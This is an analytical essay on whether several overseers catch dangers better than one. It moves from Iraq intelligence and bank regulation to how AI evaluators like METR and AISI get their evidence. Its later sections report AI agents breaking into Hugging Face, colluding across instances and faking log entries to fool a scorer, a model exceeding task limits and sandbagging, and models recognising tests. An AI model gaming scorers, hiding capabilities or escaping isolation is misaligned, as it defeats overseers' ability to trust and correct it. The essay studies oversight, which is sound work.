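At the agencies' meeting, the specialists in intercepted communications and satellite imagery sided with the CIA. The estimate could then report that "most agencies" found the tubes and Iraq's other purchases compelling. That count gave imagery specialists as much weight as nuclear experts on a question about centrifuges.

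The agencies also reached the same conclusion for incompatible reasons, as the table shows.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough by itself? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| INR | No | No | Not proven |

Only INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, rejected the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. But a reader who trusted the Energy Department about the aluminum tubes, and the CIA about everything else, would have agreed with INR. The Energy Department accepted the conclusion based on other evidence, which was thin and included the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. One of its analysts admitted that the department had not wanted to say, just before a war, that Iraq wasn't rebuilding the program.

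INR's dissent appeared at the end of the key judgements, but its view that the African uranium claims were "highly dubious" was in an annex, on page 84. The CIA's public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), begins "Iraq has continued", where the secret text had "We judge that Iraq has continued". A comparison by the Australian Parliament shows that the public version also left out the reference to INR's alternative view.

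No agency dissented from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Two analysts at the Army's centre thought the chemical stockpile was smaller than the estimate suggested, but even they put it at 10 to 100 tonnes. The extra agencies gave almost no protection against the error on these weapons.

### Was it a reasonable mistake?

The Senate committee blamed "group think", in which people adjust their opinions to fit what they think the group believes. The American political scientist Robert Jervis disagreed with much of this diagnosis in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). He accepted that analysts had made serious errors, but argued that active weapons programmes were still the most plausible explanation of what they knew. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and obstructed inspectors. Jervis argued that better analysis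 would have made the agencies less certain, but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

The earlier arithmetic supports him if we start from a different probability. Suppose Iraq's history alone made an active programme 60% likely. One report would raise this to 82%, and four independent reports would raise it to 99%. An analyst who mistook one source for four would reach the same verdict as a careful colleague, but would put the chance of error at 1% rather than 18%. That difference could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to go to war.

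The commission also did not consider the starting assumption unreasonable, but thought the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more open about how little they knew. Jervis's defence is weaker for the tubes, because the Energy Department examined the same tubes and got the answer right.

Neither the Senate committee nor the commission found that officials had pressured analysts into changing their judgements, but both relied heavily on the analysts' own accounts, which may not reveal subtler pressure. Some CIA analysts said that managers rewarded views that fitted the consensus, and two who pressed for corrections after the invasion said they were told to leave their unit. Jervis pointed out that services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. This is good evidence that pressure from Washington was not the main cause, but weaker evidence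 that the inference was sound, because those services shared intelligence.

Governments can also misuse intelligence after analysts have finished with it. Butler's inquiry found no deliberate distortion, but it concluded that "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. RFE/RL (2004) reports that the British government's public dossier left out important warnings about the limits of the evidence.

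### Team B and devil's advocates

One remedy is *competitive analysis*, in which a second group examines the same evidence and tries to reach its own conclusion. The best-known attempt was in 1976, when CIA director George H. W. Bush let outside experts, known as Team B, review secret intelligence on the Soviet Union. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims, and its members already thought the CIA was too complacent. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that such a method might already be in secret use. CIA analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq when they treated a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had hidden its weapons successfully.

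Team B was independent of the CIA, but its organisers chose people likely to err in one direction. The commission recommended competing groups with a licence "to be troublesome", and criticised Team B as an exercise that only took a harder line. On Iraq, a panel like Team B would probably have made the false alarm worse.

A *devil's advocate* is someone assigned to argue against the majority. The Senate committee found that the agencies had not used devil's advocates, or any similar method, to question whether Iraq had active programmes. Experiments suggest that the method helps, but less than real disagreement. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared three kinds of devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, and found that the sincere dissenter stimulated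 more and better ideas than any of them.

The agencies already had sincere dissenters on the tubes and on Curveball, and needed to give them more weight. An appointed critic would have been more useful on chemical weapons, where nobody was arguing that Iraq had none.

### Marking the sources

Before the reforms, analysts reading a series of CIA reports often couldn't tell whether the reports came from one person or several. In September 2004 the CIA introduced fuller descriptions of its sources. The DIA began attaching fabrication notices to the affected reports, and agencies that supplied intelligence for a national estimate had to check their sources' reliability first. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence issued Directive 206, which required analysts to cite their sources and describe their quality.

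Such rules could have kept the known fabricator out of the estimate, and would have shown its readers how much depended on Curveball. They would have done less to change the minds of the CIA analysts who defended him, because those analysts had heard many of the warnings and believed him anyway. American rules also cannot force a foreign service to identify its source. The CIA repeatedly asked to question Curveball, but did not get access to him until March 2004, a year after the invasion.

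## Is one regulator safer than several?

When several agencies miss a danger, governments often respond by merging them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States moved all or part of 22 agencies into a new Department of Homeland Security. After the financial crisis, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and transferred its duties to the remaining bank supervisors. Britain did the opposite after the same crisis, replacing its single financial regulator with two in 2013.

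### The arguments for one and for several

A single regulator can see a whole company, including a risky line of business that each of several regulators might assume another is supervising. It also can't blame another regulator if something goes wrong.

With one regulator, firms also cannot shop for a lenient supervisor. Such shopping can lead to what *A Cross-Country Analysis of the Bank Supervisory Framework and Bank Performance* (Barth, Nolle and colleagues, 2002) calls a "competition in laxity". The mortgage lender Countrywide seems to have shopped around. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) reports that it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency was looking harder at its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve disliked some of its riskier loans.

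Supervisors who work in different ways may learn things that a single approach would miss. A single large regulator may also become slow or too powerful, and no other regulator can correct its mistakes. Čihák and Podpiera (2006), in *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?*, point out that the managers of a single regulator may not understand everything they are responsible for.

Merging regulators also has drawbacks. Australia combined its supervisors of banks and insurers in 1998. A later review found that supervision got worse for a while because experienced staff had left and newcomers had to supervise several kinds of firm at once.

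Several regulators can either all examine every firm or divide the firms among themselves, though much of this debate treats these as one arrangement. Suppose that every firm adopts the same dangerous practice, and that each regulator independently has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of overlooking it.

| Arrangement | Some firms get away with it | All firms get away with it |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator for all firms | 10% | 10% |
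| Ten regulators, each with a tenth of the firms | 65% | Almost 0% |
| Two regulators that both examine every firm, and either can act | 1% | 1% |

Dividing the firms among ten regulators protects against a mistake that affects the whole industry, but makes it much more likely that at least one regulator makes a mistake. This may be a good tradeoff for banks, because an economy can cope with trouble at a tenth of its banks more easily than at all of them. It would be a bad one for AI if a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe. Landau's argument for redundancy applies only to the last row, where the regulators examine the same firms.

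### Two examiners at the same banks

Regulators are hard to compare fairly because a lenient one may attract weaker firms. American banks with a state charter (a licence from a state government) allow a fairer comparison. They have both a state and a federal supervisor, and a 1994 law meant to reduce bureaucracy led the two to take turns examining most of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Which supervisor examined a bank next therefore depended on the schedule, not on the bank's condition.

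Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation to compare the ratings of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. The examiners applied the same rules and the same five-point scale, but federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average. This is equivalent to rating about one bank in ten a full point worse. The difference is large for ratings that seldom change, at about a third of the standard deviation of a bank's rating over time.

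Federal examiners made 62% of the 5,946 downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. The true gap may be wider, because some banks began adjusting their accounts in the six months before a federal examination.

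State examiners seem to have been softer mainly because they cared more about the local economy. Where unemployment was one standard deviation higher than usual, the gap between state and federal examiners was about 50% larger. State examiners were also softer in states that spent less of their budget on training. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job. Examiners were tougher in the states where they most often moved into finance.

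Federal examiners were stricter, and there is some evidence that their extra downgrades were accurate rather than false alarms. Banks that they had rated much worse than state examiners did were more likely to get into serious trouble later, defined as a rating of 4 or 5. This is partly circular, because the same examiners gave those ratings. But the gap between federal and state ratings was also wider in states where more banks failed, and banks didn't lend noticeably less after a federal examination. Agarwal and colleagues accept that these patterns don't prove leniency caused the failures. In their draft abstract, they wrote that inconsistent regulators make regulation less effective, but in the published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators*, they wrote only that they "may" do so.

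Before federal and state supervisors began taking turns, both oversaw a bank in every period. After the switch, the banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points compared with those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Agarwal and colleagues regard the switch as close to a move from one regulator to several, because they assume that the stricter examiner had prevailed when both were involved. But the banks had two regulators throughout, and the switch meant that each bank faced only one of them at a time.

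Suppose, again with invented numbers, that federal examiners miss 20% of weak banks and state examiners miss 40%. If they take turns, each examining half the banks in a given year, they miss 30% of weak banks that year, compared with 20% if federal examiners did all the exams. If both examined every bank and either could downgrade it, they would miss at most 20%, and only 8% if their misses were independent. Federal examiners will do the next exam of any weak bank that state examiners miss, so taking turns mainly delays detection. If a bank is failing quickly, a delay of 12 or 18 months could be very expensive.

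The rotation is good evidence that regulators with the same rules can reach different verdicts, and that the way they combine their work affects how strict they are. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether one regulator is better than two.

### Comparing countries

Economists have used different measures to study whether countries with one supervisor do better. Barth, Nolle and colleagues looked at bank profits in the published version of *Cross-Country Analysis* (2003). In *Bank Safety and Soundness and the Structure of Bank Supervision* (2002), Barth, Dopico and colleagues looked at whether banks had enough capital and ready cash. Čihák and Podpiera used assessments of how well supervisors followed international standards. Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn examined how well economies withstood the crisis of 2008–09 in *The economic crisis* (2013).

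| What the study measured | Countries | Which did better? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank profits | 55 | One supervisor, slightly, but not when the economists used a second source of data |
| Capital and ready cash | 70 | One supervisor |
| Compliance with international standards | 65 for banking, 36 for all three sectors | One supervisor, though in banking much of the gap reflected national income |
| Resilience in the crisis | 102 | Less consolidated supervision |

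In the third study, countries with a single supervisor for banks, insurers and securities firms scored about 14 points higher on banking supervision, on a scale from 30 to 120. But these countries also tended to be richer, and once Čihák and Podpiera allowed for income, the gap fell to about 5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the advantage in insurance and securities supervision remained. They did not find that merging supervisors saved a significant number of staff.

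Comparisons like these rest on few examples, so a handful of unusual countries could determine the result. Only 8 of the 58 countries in Barth, Dopico and colleagues' main group had more than one bank supervisor, and only 12 of the 65 in Čihák and Podpiera's had a fully merged supervisor.

Governments also tend to reform supervision during or after a crisis, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Sweden created its single supervisor in 1991, a year into a banking crisis, but a simple count would list it as a country with a single supervisor and a crisis. Governments often copy each other's reforms, so their choices are not independent.

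Even counting supervisors is difficult. Barth and colleagues compared two sources and found that they disagreed about whether 9 of 53 countries had one bank supervisor or several. The correlation between the sources was only 0.31. The economists' two accounts of how a single supervisor affects profits also conflict. According to the 2003 abstract, a single supervisor seemed to help profits, but the effect disappeared with the second source. Barth, Dopico and colleagues report that the first source showed no effect and that corrections for eight countries made a single supervisor look harmful. In both accounts, reclassifying a few countries changed the result.

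The measures of success are also ambiguous. High profits can hide danger, as they did at Washington Mutual. Barth, Dopico and colleagues interpret low capital as a sign of lax supervision, but it may also mean that banks have fewer bad loans to protect against. Eichengreen and Dincer (2011), in *Who Should Supervise?*, favour the second explanation for countries with independent supervisors outside the central bank, where banks held less capital and had fewer bad loans.

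The result for 2008–09 is the hardest to interpret. Bocconi's *Financial Supervision and Central Banking Improvements Which Backfired* notes that studies before the crisis had found weak evidence that merging supervisors helped. Masciandaro and colleagues found the opposite, but they also found that countries with better-governed supervisors were less resilient. That is probably because countries with modern supervisors also had large financial industries that were more exposed to the crisis, not because good governance made the recession worse. If so, the same exposure could explain the result on merged supervisors.

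These studies give a government little reason to prefer either one regulator or several, because none measured how often supervisors missed a danger or whether a second supervisor caught what the first missed.

### Why Britain split its regulator

Britain went from ten supervisory agencies to one when it created the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in 1997. The FSA came to oversee nearly the whole financial industry, from the largest banks to small financial advisers. The Bank of England was responsible for the stability of the financial system, and the Treasury would decide whether to spend public money on a rescue.

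In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended heavily on short-term borrowing. The FSA admitted the following year that it had not supervised the bank properly. The government later had to rescue much larger banks.

The government that took office in 2010 argued that nobody had clearly been responsible for spotting risks across the whole system, such as the rapid growth of debt. The Bank of England was supposed to watch the system but had few powers to act, while the FSA had powers but concentrated on individual firms. The government also thought the FSA had too many jobs, since judging whether a bank could survive large losses requires different skills from judging whether a salesman had misled a customer.

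On 1 April 2013 two bodies took over from the Financial Services Authority. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises how firms treat their customers and the markets, and the soundness of smaller firms. A new committee at the Bank watches for risks to the system as a whole. Masciandaro and Pansini (2011), in *The Economic Crisis*, had asked whether separate institutions for individual firms and for the whole system would provide more checks and balances.

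A British bank now has two regulators, but they look for different dangers. If the first misjudges whether a bank can absorb losses, the second is unlikely to notice, because it mainly looks at how the bank treats customers. Any gain in safety from having two would have to come from giving each a clearer job and making somebody responsible for the whole system.

Britain might not count as having changed in a study like Čihák and Podpiera's, because they classed Australia and the Netherlands, which divide the work in much the same way, as having a single supervisor. The absence of another crisis on the scale of 2008 doesn't show that the split worked, since new international rules also made banks hold much more capital.

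### Joining up intelligence after 11 September

The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that agencies had held important information but had not put it together. In early 2000, the CIA learned that one future hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not get them onto a watch list until late August 2001, and the FBI failed to find them in time. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix had warned about suspicious students at flight schools. In August, agents in Minnesota arrested another flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, without knowing about the Phoenix warning.

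Each of these agencies held a different piece of the evidence, so they could not serve as backups for each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts need four pieces to recognise a plot, and that each of four agencies independently passes on its piece 80% of the time. All four pieces then arrive only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Having more agencies makes success less likely if each holds something the others need.

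The Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003, did little to fix this. It brought together agencies for borders, customs, transport security and disaster relief, but the CIA and the FBI stayed outside it. Congress also left its own oversight divided. The 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over the new department.

The merger that created the Department of Homeland Security may also have harmed work that had little to do with terrorism. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had reported directly to the president before it joined the department. After FEMA responded poorly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, critics argued that it had lost money, staff and influence in a department focused mainly on terrorism. FEMA's leadership was also weak, so the merger was probably not the only cause of the poor response.

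In December 2004, following the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the US intelligence agencies and gave a new National Counterterrorism Center the job of combining what they knew about terrorism. The agencies remained separate, so this attempt to centralise intelligence increased the number of organisations.

The American judge Richard Posner objected that central control would reduce competition between analysts and leave the president with fewer interpretations of uncertain evidence. The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes supports his objection, because the agencies that were right about the tubes were separate enough to dissent. Congress took some account of this concern by requiring the new director to ensure that analysts considered alternative explanations.

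The 9/11 Commission mainly wanted agencies to share evidence, while Posner mainly wanted them to keep separate judgements. A government can do both if every agency sees the evidence but reaches and records its own judgement.

Two agencies may miss the same danger even when both have access to the relevant information. On 25 December 2009 a Nigerian passenger, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit, but his bomb failed to explode properly. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. A White House review found that analysts at both the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center could have seen the relevant information, and that both organisations were supposed to look for such plots, but neither uncovered this one. Congress had largely solved the problem of access in this case and had provided a backup. This one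 failure doesn't show that the reforms were useless, since the public hears less about plots that analysts discover.

### What the number of regulators can predict

Having more regulators creates more boundaries where a risk can fall outside both regulators' mandates or a warning can fail to reach the right person. If firms can choose their regulator, they also have a better chance of finding a lenient one. A single regulator avoids these problems, but if it gets something wrong, nobody else has the authority to act.

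Whether regulators will catch a particular danger depends far less on how many there are than on whether more than one has a mandate to look for it, whether each can get its own evidence, and whether any of them can act alone. American state banks had two supervisors both before and after the rotation began, yet supervision became more lenient. At Washington Mutual, the FDIC had the mandate but lacked access to the evidence and, in practice, the power to act alone.

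In the imagined virus case, merging AISI with the developer's safety team would remove almost no protection against the trick of splitting the dangerous question into forty smaller ones, because both asked the question whole. But it would remove much of the protection against a developer that hid its results. Giving AISI the power to block a release would not add an overseer, but it would matter if AISI found the trick.

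## Do AI overseers gather their own evidence?

Most AI overseers depend on developers for what they know about a model before its release, much as the FDIC depended on the Office of Thrift Supervision for access to Washington Mutual. Such an overseer may still interpret the evidence better than the developer, as the Energy Department did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. But it will probably miss a danger that the evidence doesn't show.

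### Four grades of evidence

The table sorts evidence about the imagined virus model by how much control the developer has over it.

| Grade of evidence | Example | Who decides what it covers? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's written account | A statement on the company's website that the risk is low | The developer |
| The developer's test results | The safety team's questions and the model's refusals | The developer |
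| Outside tests by permission | The evaluator's two weeks of cleverer phrasings | The evaluator, within limits the developer sets |
| Evidence obtained by legal power | Documents or model access that the EU AI Office demands | The public body, within limits the law sets |

Legal power lets a public body choose which evidence it sees, but the developer may still have produced that evidence. Suppose a court made the developer hand over every virus test it had run. The complete records would be good evidence that the developer had hidden nothing, but they would be poor evidence that the model was safe, because none of the tests would have included the forty questions. To learn something the developer doesn't know, a public body has to arrange new tests, as the EU AI Office can through the experts it appoints.

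### Tracing one claim

A *system card* is the technical report that a developer publishes about a new model. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two models from 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low. It reasoned that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers and was speeding up their research no faster than existing trends suggested. It added that outside tests by METR had produced consistent findings.

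The claim began with Anthropic's staff, who could compare the model with their own colleagues. METR could test what the model could do, but such tests don't show how much faster Anthropic's research is going. The claim can pass from the card to European and Californian officials, through the documents that developers must supply or publish, and to anyone else who reads it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, carefully compares the card for the previous models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. Its stated aim was to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not to test the models.

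The claim that the risk is low has only two sources, Anthropic and METR, no matter how many of these readers repeat it. METR also relied on access from Anthropic.

Other findings in the card had less outside evidence behind them.

| Finding about the 5.1 models | Grade of evidence | Who set the terms? |
|---|---|---|
| The risk from automated AI research is low | Anthropic's written account | Anthropic |
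| METR's tests are consistent with that judgement | Outside tests by permission | Anthropic granted the access and reported the result |
| They have the strongest hacking abilities of any model Anthropic has released | Anthropic's test results | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1 can have the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 | Anthropic's written account, held "with some uncertainty" | Anthropic |
| The risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour is low, up from very low | Anthropic's written account, after recent incidents | Anthropic |

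None of these findings depended on legal power. METR reviewed part of the risk report on which Anthropic based its judgement about misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR did not publish its review until 20 October, when organisations were already using the models.

Evaluators who need a developer's permission to test a model can still find serious problems. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The institute also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes went beyond its task, even when the instructions made the limits explicit. In a minority of cases, the model took actions such as simulated attacks on the software supply chain, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI published these findings in its own system card. Anthropic also includes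 outside findings in its system cards. Its newer card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains a METR report on the model's capabilities, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public therefore often learns of outside findings from a document that the developer writes.

### What developers ask in return

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. Developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

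Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Auditors at the highest level could rule out any serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading companies soon adopt the second-lowest level, which would give auditors more non-public information and have them examine the whole organisation.

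Two METR projects show what the contracts can contain. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI tried retraining it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and results, a more limited check than running its own tests. OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope, and METR made 17. A nondisclosure agreement also required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account of the review.

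In the second, more in-depth project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes as it works. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in public, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

If developers must approve what an evaluator publishes, they can block warnings, which also makes the absence of a warning weaker evidence that a model is safe. As a hypothetical example, suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and an evaluator recognises nine in ten of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator publishes freely, a model that receives no warning has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If developers block half of the warnings, a model with no published warning has a 5.8% chance. Readers who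 don't know how often developers block warnings can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Charnock and colleagues suggest better conditions for *embedded assessments*, in which evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether the missing details mattered to their conclusions. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to explain why. Serious concerns would go to the company's board, and eventually to government if nobody dealt with them.

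Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production, where the law gives them a right of entry. An embedded AI evaluator would have only the access that the developer had agreed to. A contract may be enough while relations are good, but it would be less reliable after a damaging report, when the company might prefer not to renew it.

### How one request removed a layer

Bodies other than the developer can also cut off an overseer's access. In September 2026, Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision worried officials in London, who had worked with the company on earlier models.

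Two weeks later Politico reported a likely reason. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic appeared to have complied. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

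By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the administration.

The request had a defensible purpose, since a model with strong hacking abilities could do damage if it spread before anyone had fixed the flaws it could exploit. The request was also for a delay, not a permanent ban. But if the American tests last until the release date, the delay means Britain can't check the model before release. In the hypothetical virus case, the American officials tested only for hacking, so their review would not have replaced AISI's questions about viruses.

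This differs from the common causes that engineers usually study, because AISI would have had no model to test, even though its methods would have been as good as before. In the earlier example of three independent overseers, losing one raises the share of dangerous models that gets past all of them from 0.1% to 1%. One request could have done this to the models of two leading developers at once, without changing any law.

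The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access nor action, as the episode illustrates. The committee wants a legal right of access, but also notes that American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there. That would help less against a foreign government's request, because a developer facing both demands might delay selling in Britain.

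### Ten institutes and three joint tests

Government institutes can also depend on each other. Ten of them belong to an international network that has published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records who did what in each test. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and hacking, and the third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

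| Institute | Tests with a recorded role | Tests it led or designed new parts of | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All ten institutes took part in the second exercise, but only four are recorded as running models. Fewer than four checked any one danger, because only Britain ran the hacking tests. In the third exercise, six of the nine participants ran models.

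Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks for the agents on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform and supplied the grading instructions. The AI graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were among those best able to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the grading. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of work caused the errors.

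The EU AI Office had the opposite role in the third exercise, running hacking tests that others had designed.

These records may make the institutes look more dependent than they were. Reports tend to describe the leaders' work more fully, and Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles. The exercises were also meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a model was safe to release, so it made sense to share the work. Anyone could download the models used in the pilot and the language tests, so developers' permission wasn't the main obstacle, but an institute still needs computers, staff and money to run them.

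### Models that recognise tests

An overseer with all of these could still learn little if the model can detect when someone is testing it. Most tests rely on the model behaving the same way afterwards. A model might recognise a test because the task is unusually tidy or resembles tests described in its training data. If it then behaves well until the test is over, the overseer learns nothing about its ordinary behaviour from its good answers.

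Test recognition is therefore a common cause of failure among overseers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five dangerous models recognises every test and behaves well during it, and that three overseers each independently miss one in ten of the rest. Each overseer then misses 28% of dangerous models, while 20.1% get past all three, and about 20% would still get past a hundred such overseers.

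A model that recognises only some tests is less of a problem if it recognises them at random. If it has an independent 50% chance of recognising each test, it has only about a one in 1,000 chance of recognising all ten in a set. But if the tests look alike, a model that recognises one will probably recognise the rest. One evaluator whose tests resemble ordinary use could then be more useful than several with similar tests.

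Anthropic tries to measure whether a model recognises a test by looking at its internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and had let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The model may have been more careful because it thought someone was watching, or less careful because it thought nothing was at stake. The 43% therefore makes good results harder to interpret, but it is not a rate of deception.

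Models may also hide what they can do. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught. This doesn't show that the model would do so unprompted, but if one did, every overseer testing its knowledge of viruses could record the same poor result and be falsely reassured.

Overseers can look for evidence that doesn't depend on how a model behaves in tests, such as its internal activity, its training data and records of its ordinary use. For the leading closed models, the developer holds almost all of this evidence. As models get better at recognising tests, outside overseers will have more need of evidence that only the developer can provide.

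### What METR saw inside OpenAI

METR got some of this evidence after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 joined the attack.

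METR's investigators read the agents' chains of thought, with AI help, which gave them evidence about motive. An evaluator who could only send the model questions would have learned none of what they found. Many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they wanted to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions, so some learned to fake entries in it. METR found faked entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts.

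The faked entries also show that records of what a model did are not always reliable. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people, and they did not seem to hide their reasoning. A model that tried to deceive people and hid its reasoning would be much harder to investigate.

Who selected the evidence mattered too. OpenAI first invited the team for two days and gave it about 285 transcripts, which staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample couldn't show what share of the agents stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out such limits, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, including some from the first set. METR substantially revised its report.

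OpenAI still controlled much of what METR could examine and publish. It set the dates the investigation covered, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

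METR has listed what a thorough investigation of this kind needs, and The Decoder summarises the list. The table compares the main items with what the team had at OpenAI.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had locked away from its own researchers too |
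| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering the vast majority of the agents on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search the training data | None: how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse them. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose own agents had taken part in the incident. Nothing suggests that Sol protected those agents, but METR found that it sometimes overlooked tampering. A model from another company might have overlooked different cases.

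METR's staff also acknowledged that a harsh report could discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this concern had affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

### Evidence that developers don't control

The break-in also produced evidence outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had its own records and reported that it had cut off the agents on 13 July, which matched what METR found in the agents' transcripts. Agreement between the victim's records and the attacker's is much stronger evidence than agreement between two readers of the same system card.

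Incidents can also correct judgements based on tests. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour because of incidents that had recently come to light. On 9 October, according to the Straits Times, President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. A duty to report makes it harder for developers to keep quiet about an incident, but they still have to notice it and usually write the first account of it. Evidence from a victim or a whistleblower is a useful check on that account.

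Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it without an invitation. Outsiders do find dangers, as the hazards in the Belfer Center's collection show. But a developer can still close an account or stop providing free use. Adan and colleagues give the example of Uhura, a set of tests in African languages whose designers depended partly on free credits from OpenAI. Testers have more independence with a model they can download, because the developer can't take it back.

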